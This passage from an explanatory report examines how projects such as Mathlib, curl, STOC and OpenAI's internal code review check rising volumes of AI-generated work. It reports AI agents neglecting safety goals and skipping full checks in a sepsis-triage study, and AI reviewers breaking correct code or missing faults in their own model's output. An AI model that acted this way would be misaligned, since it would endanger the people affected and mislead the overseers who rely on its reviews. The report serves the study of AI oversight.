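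AI reviewers who read only the text were poor judges of such faults. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Turning criticisms into programs and running them on the data was more informative. When run, 77 of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The agents also interpreted results poorly. In 68% of the abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed.

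Even a replication can miss a bad research design. Suppose families had to apply for the cash grant, and the study compared applicants with everyone else. Parents who care more about school may be more likely to apply, so their children might have attended more often anyway. Rerunning the code would still give four points every time. Adjusting for the parents' education might change little, and a study in another district with the same application process could repeat the bias. To find the bias, someone has to ask why some families got the grant and others didn't.

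AI can leave people less time for such questions. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes teams that used several AI tools to write empirical papers against a deadline. The tools produced material faster than the teams could evaluate it together, and members worked in private AI sessions, which made it harder to understand what the others had done.

Reviewing the design before any agent runs the study can save time, especially if agents will apply it to many datasets. Many psychologists already preregister a plan, but a plan helps only if someone compares it with the finished work. In the *Psychological Science* project, 42 of the 50 reports on preregistered research found a departure from the plan, and in 17 of those cases the article disclosed none of its departures.

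## How the cases compare, and which checks can handle more AI output

The nine projects check different things, and each tends to miss errors of a particular kind:

| Project | What the check covers | Who or what checks | Effort compared with producing the work | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath | Each step of a proof | Mathematicians who want to build on it | High, because someone has to follow the argument | Small mistakes in the long written version |
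| Equational Theories Project | Proofs of statements fixed in advance | Lean's kernel | Very little human time per proof | Poor design and faults in unverified scripts |
| Mathlib | Design, reuse and fit, once Lean has accepted the proofs | Volunteer reviewers and maintainers | High, often over several rounds | Problems that appear only as the library grows |
| Tau Ceti, Lean Pool and Palomar | Proofs, and whether statements match their sources | Kernels for proofs and mostly AI for statements | Little human time, but sometimes expensive AI review | Unfaithful statements that look right |
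| Erdős problems website | Correctness, novelty and what Erdős meant | Volunteers and outside experts, sometimes with Lean | Often more than getting the answer from AI | Forgotten earlier solutions |
| Wikipedia | Edits, mostly after publication | Bots, volunteers and readers | Seconds to undo an edit, but far longer to check a source | Plausible errors on pages that few people watch |
| Open-source software | Whether a change works and belongs in the project | Tests, AI reviewers and maintainers | Often more than writing the patch with AI | Flaws that cause no visible trouble |
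| Community Notes | Whether people who usually disagree find a note helpful | Volunteer raters and a scoring algorithm | About 7.6 hours of rating per AI note shown | Mistakes that favour neither side |
| Reproduction games | Whether data and code give the published results | Teams of researchers, with or without AI | A day, compared with months or years for the study | Bad data and flawed research designs |

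In most of these projects, each new submission takes someone's time. The Equational Theories Project is the clearest exception, because Lean checked the proofs and people had to read the definitions only once.

Suppose a project receives 100 submissions a week and its reviewers can judge 60. The backlog grows by 40 a week. After a year it reaches 2,080, and a new submission has to wait about 35 weeks. If submissions then double, the backlog grows by 140 a week, three and a half times as fast.

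To stop the original growth in the backlog, reviewers would have to spend 40% less time on each submission, or something else would have to settle 40 of the 100. If the same reviewers take a quick first look at every submission, they have to settle more than 40 that way, because the first look also uses their time. If a full review takes an hour and a first look takes six minutes, looking at all 100 uses ten of the 60 hours available. That leaves time for 50 full reviews, so reviewers have to settle the other 50 at the first look.

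### Certificates, and what people still have to read

A mechanical certificate is evidence that a computer can check completely, such as a formal proof or one of Polymath8's admissible sets. Certificates handle large volumes better than any other check in these projects. Checking more of them takes more computer time but hardly any more human time, and nobody has to trust the author. They work only for claims that somebody has stated exactly, which rules out most software changes and nearly all empirical research.

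People still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but Yanahama and Sannai's tool can merge the reading lists for several theorems. If ten theorems rest on the same 14 definitions, a reader has 24 items to check, compared with 150 if ten people each checked one theorem separately. The tool also lets a team record its confidence in each item, so members can divide the reading without repeating it. Merging the lists would save nothing for ten theorems from unrelated projects, so AI output is easier to check when it builds on definitions that people have already read.

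Reviewers of ordinary code can also reduce how much they read. DataFusion's maintainers had a contributor shrink an oversized patch, and cargo-vet users share audits. But a proof assistant's kernel verifies the parts of a proof that nobody reads, whereas a company that skips audited code relies on the auditor having read it well.

### Making contributors do more before review

AI has removed much of the effort that used to discourage careless submissions, so some projects have added requirements to replace it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted several for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reason: AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them, and such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers.

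STOC allows each author at most five submissions. Papers carry their authors' names, and the organisers post them publicly, partly to discourage unfinished drafts. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but every listed author must be human and responsible for the contents.

Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work, with at least one of them visible. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

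Requiring a recorded talk is clever because it takes every author some time but takes reviewers none unless they choose to watch. It is also a better test than a contributor's assurance that they understood the work, which is usually all that Mathlib and GDAL have to go on. But an author can rehearse a talk that AI helped to prepare, and reviewers watching a recording can't ask follow-up questions.

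Submissions to STOC rose despite the new rules. The conference received about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without the new policies. STOC's public list shows 1,665, although some may have dropped out at the video deadline on 16 November. Two related conferences had already seen increases of 50% and 66%. Nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received under the old rules, so the policies may still have reduced submissions.

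A limit per person restricts the total only if the number of people is limited too. At five papers each, 333 authors working alone could have submitted every paper on the list. If every paper needs three readers, each of the programme committee's 99 members is responsible for about 50 readings, compared with 24 at the old volume, though outside reviewers will do some of them. curl's limit of two open pull requests suits a project without deadlines better, because contributors can send more only as maintainers deal with what they have already sent.

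Projects can also use a contributor's record to decide how much attention new work needs, as Community Notes does with its daily limits for AI writers. New accounts and patient attackers such as Jia Tan already make records less reliable. AI adds to the problem because ten good patches are weaker evidence about the eleventh if a different model wrote it.

### What a filter does for reviewers

In early 2025, about 5% of the vulnerability reports that curl received were valid. Suppose an AI filter passed 90% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 reports, it would pass 45 of the 50 valid ones and 95 of the 950 invalid ones. People would receive 140 reports, of which 32% would be valid.

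Such a filter would be well worth having. At curl's minimum of 1.5 person-hours per report, the security team would spend about five hours finding each real vulnerability instead of 30. But two-thirds of the reports they read would still be wrong, and the filter would have discarded five real vulnerabilities.

The same filter looks much better or worse depending on what people send in:

| Valid before filtering | Valid after filtering |
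|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 15% | 61% |

For 90% of the reports that get through to be valid, without losing any more valid ones, the filter could pass only one in every 190 invalid reports. This may be difficult for current models. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

### Undoing mistakes and checking samples

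Wikipedia's practice of undoing bad edits after they appear would also suit AI output whose faults are easy to notice and do no lasting harm. It works best early, because maintainers can easily delete a bad definition from a library on the day it arrives, but not after a hundred other results depend on it.

Checking a random sample can show whether a large batch of work is good enough to keep. If reviewers find no faults in 300 randomly chosen items, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the batch is faulty. If 1% were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good items in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

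Wang and colleagues' system wrote 153,853 lines of Lean containing 4,116 declarations. At five minutes each, checking all of them would take 343 hours, while checking a sample of 300 would take 25. If reviewers found no unfaithful declarations in the sample, the library could still contain up to about 40. The check would also miss any faults that the reviewers can't recognise. If they notice only half of the faults they look at, finding none in 300 declarations would mean the true fault rate is below about 2%, rather than 1%.

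Sampling is least useful for finding rare but catastrophic flaws. If one software change in 10,000 contains such a flaw, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. Reviewers would have to check about 30,000 changes without finding a flaw to be confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. Sampling is therefore reasonable for textbook exercises or encyclopedia edits, where one more mistake does limited harm, but not as the main protection for a bank's payment system.

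Sampling can also measure how well another check works. A project that lets AI approve most contributions could have people review a random selection of the approvals. Otherwise, the project would learn about errors the AI missed only when they caused trouble.

### Adding more AI reviewers

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults together miss 4% if their misses are independent, and up to 20% if their misses coincide. More generally, the share that both miss is

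m² + φm(1 − m)

where m is the share that each reviewer misses. The correlation between their misses, φ, is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for reviewers who always miss the same faults.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models made judgments such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation on the main test was 0.39. At that correlation, if two reviewers each miss 20%, about 10% would get past both.

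Adding models to a panel helps surprisingly little when their errors are correlated. Kohli estimates that k models are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the correlation between their errors. This gives 2.2 votes for the nine models, and adding more models at the same correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The study counted the answer most of 100 people chose as correct, and some questions were ambiguous, so these figures may not carry over to proofs or code.

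*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found that models make similar mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. But they also made fewer mistakes, so a panel of stronger models may still let fewer errors through.

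On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote selects the most common answer even when a less common one is right.

Choosing a panel's models for their differences helps a little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found panels of five or seven models in which replacing one or two of the strongest with weaker ones made the errors more varied and the verdicts slightly more accurate. But it is hard to predict which models will differ in their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training did not remove the errors that models shared.

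Reviewing work is a different task from voting on an answer, and two experiments tested it directly. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other developer's strongest model did not do significantly worse than this mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song worked alone and could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews, but even the best pair missed many of the errors.

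A reviewer can also break correct work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models in which one wrote a program and the other could revise it without running it. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed the tests from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three but broke 13, and the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. Projects can avoid some of this damage by running the tests on both versions before they accept a reviewer's changes.

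Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) discusses a system that runs a logic solver only when five models split three to two. This uses the solver where it can change the outcome, but it misses questions that every model gets wrong in the same way. Finding those would require checking a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

### AI review at OpenAI

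*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI uses a model to review every pull request inside the company. The reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

They deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. In their account, a comment is worth making when this quantity is positive:

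p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the effort of checking it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. If a correct comment saves an hour, checking takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, the comment is worth making only if it has at least a 38% chance of being correct. If the bug would take 1,000 minutes to deal with later, a 3% chance is enough. Reviewers should therefore report a possible security flaw on much weaker evidence than they would need to report a clumsy variable name.

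The model commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's Codex agent had written entirely. Developers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written code. The model evidently finds things that developers consider worth fixing, but these figures don't measure how much it misses.

The misses matter more than usual because the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar response rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's work, but this is weak evidence because nobody knows how many faults each group of pull requests contained. On a set of known faults, the reviewer consistently found a larger share in human-written code than in Codex's. This could mean that the model overlooks the same faults when reviewing as when writing, or just that the faults in Codex's code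 were harder to find.

Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. This mistake is more dangerous when the reviewer is set up to avoid false alarms, because it leaves many possible problems unreported. Trębacz and colleagues report seeing fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, but they give no figures. Their account also dates from December 2025, several generations of models ago.

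### Making one reviewer responsible

When several reviewers look at the same work, each may leave a problem for somebody else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in AI agents. They asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data provided made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

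In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about five or less for two weaker models. But stronger models did not always have larger gaps. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

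Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they found it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of that gap. They accounted for much less of the gap on the recommender.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was both to have the manager write a document of safety requirements and to make one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file.

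The study used only Claude models, and its safety score rewards caution. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, at $4,000 each. The safety lead may therefore have made the programs more cautious without making them better at recognising sepsis. Still, it is worrying that dividing the work led the agents to neglect one goal when they had been told about both.

Human projects also benefit when one person is responsible for the whole. Kowalski read all 163 pages of the Polymath8 paper because its authors had written the sections separately, and Rust requires anyone submitting AI-created code to find a willing reviewer first. But that person needs time as well as authority. If 20 agents each produce ten changes a day and each change takes 15 minutes to review, one person would need 50 hours to review a day's changes. The project would have to cut the agents' output,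 or have that person read the riskiest changes and rely on certificates and random samples for the rest.
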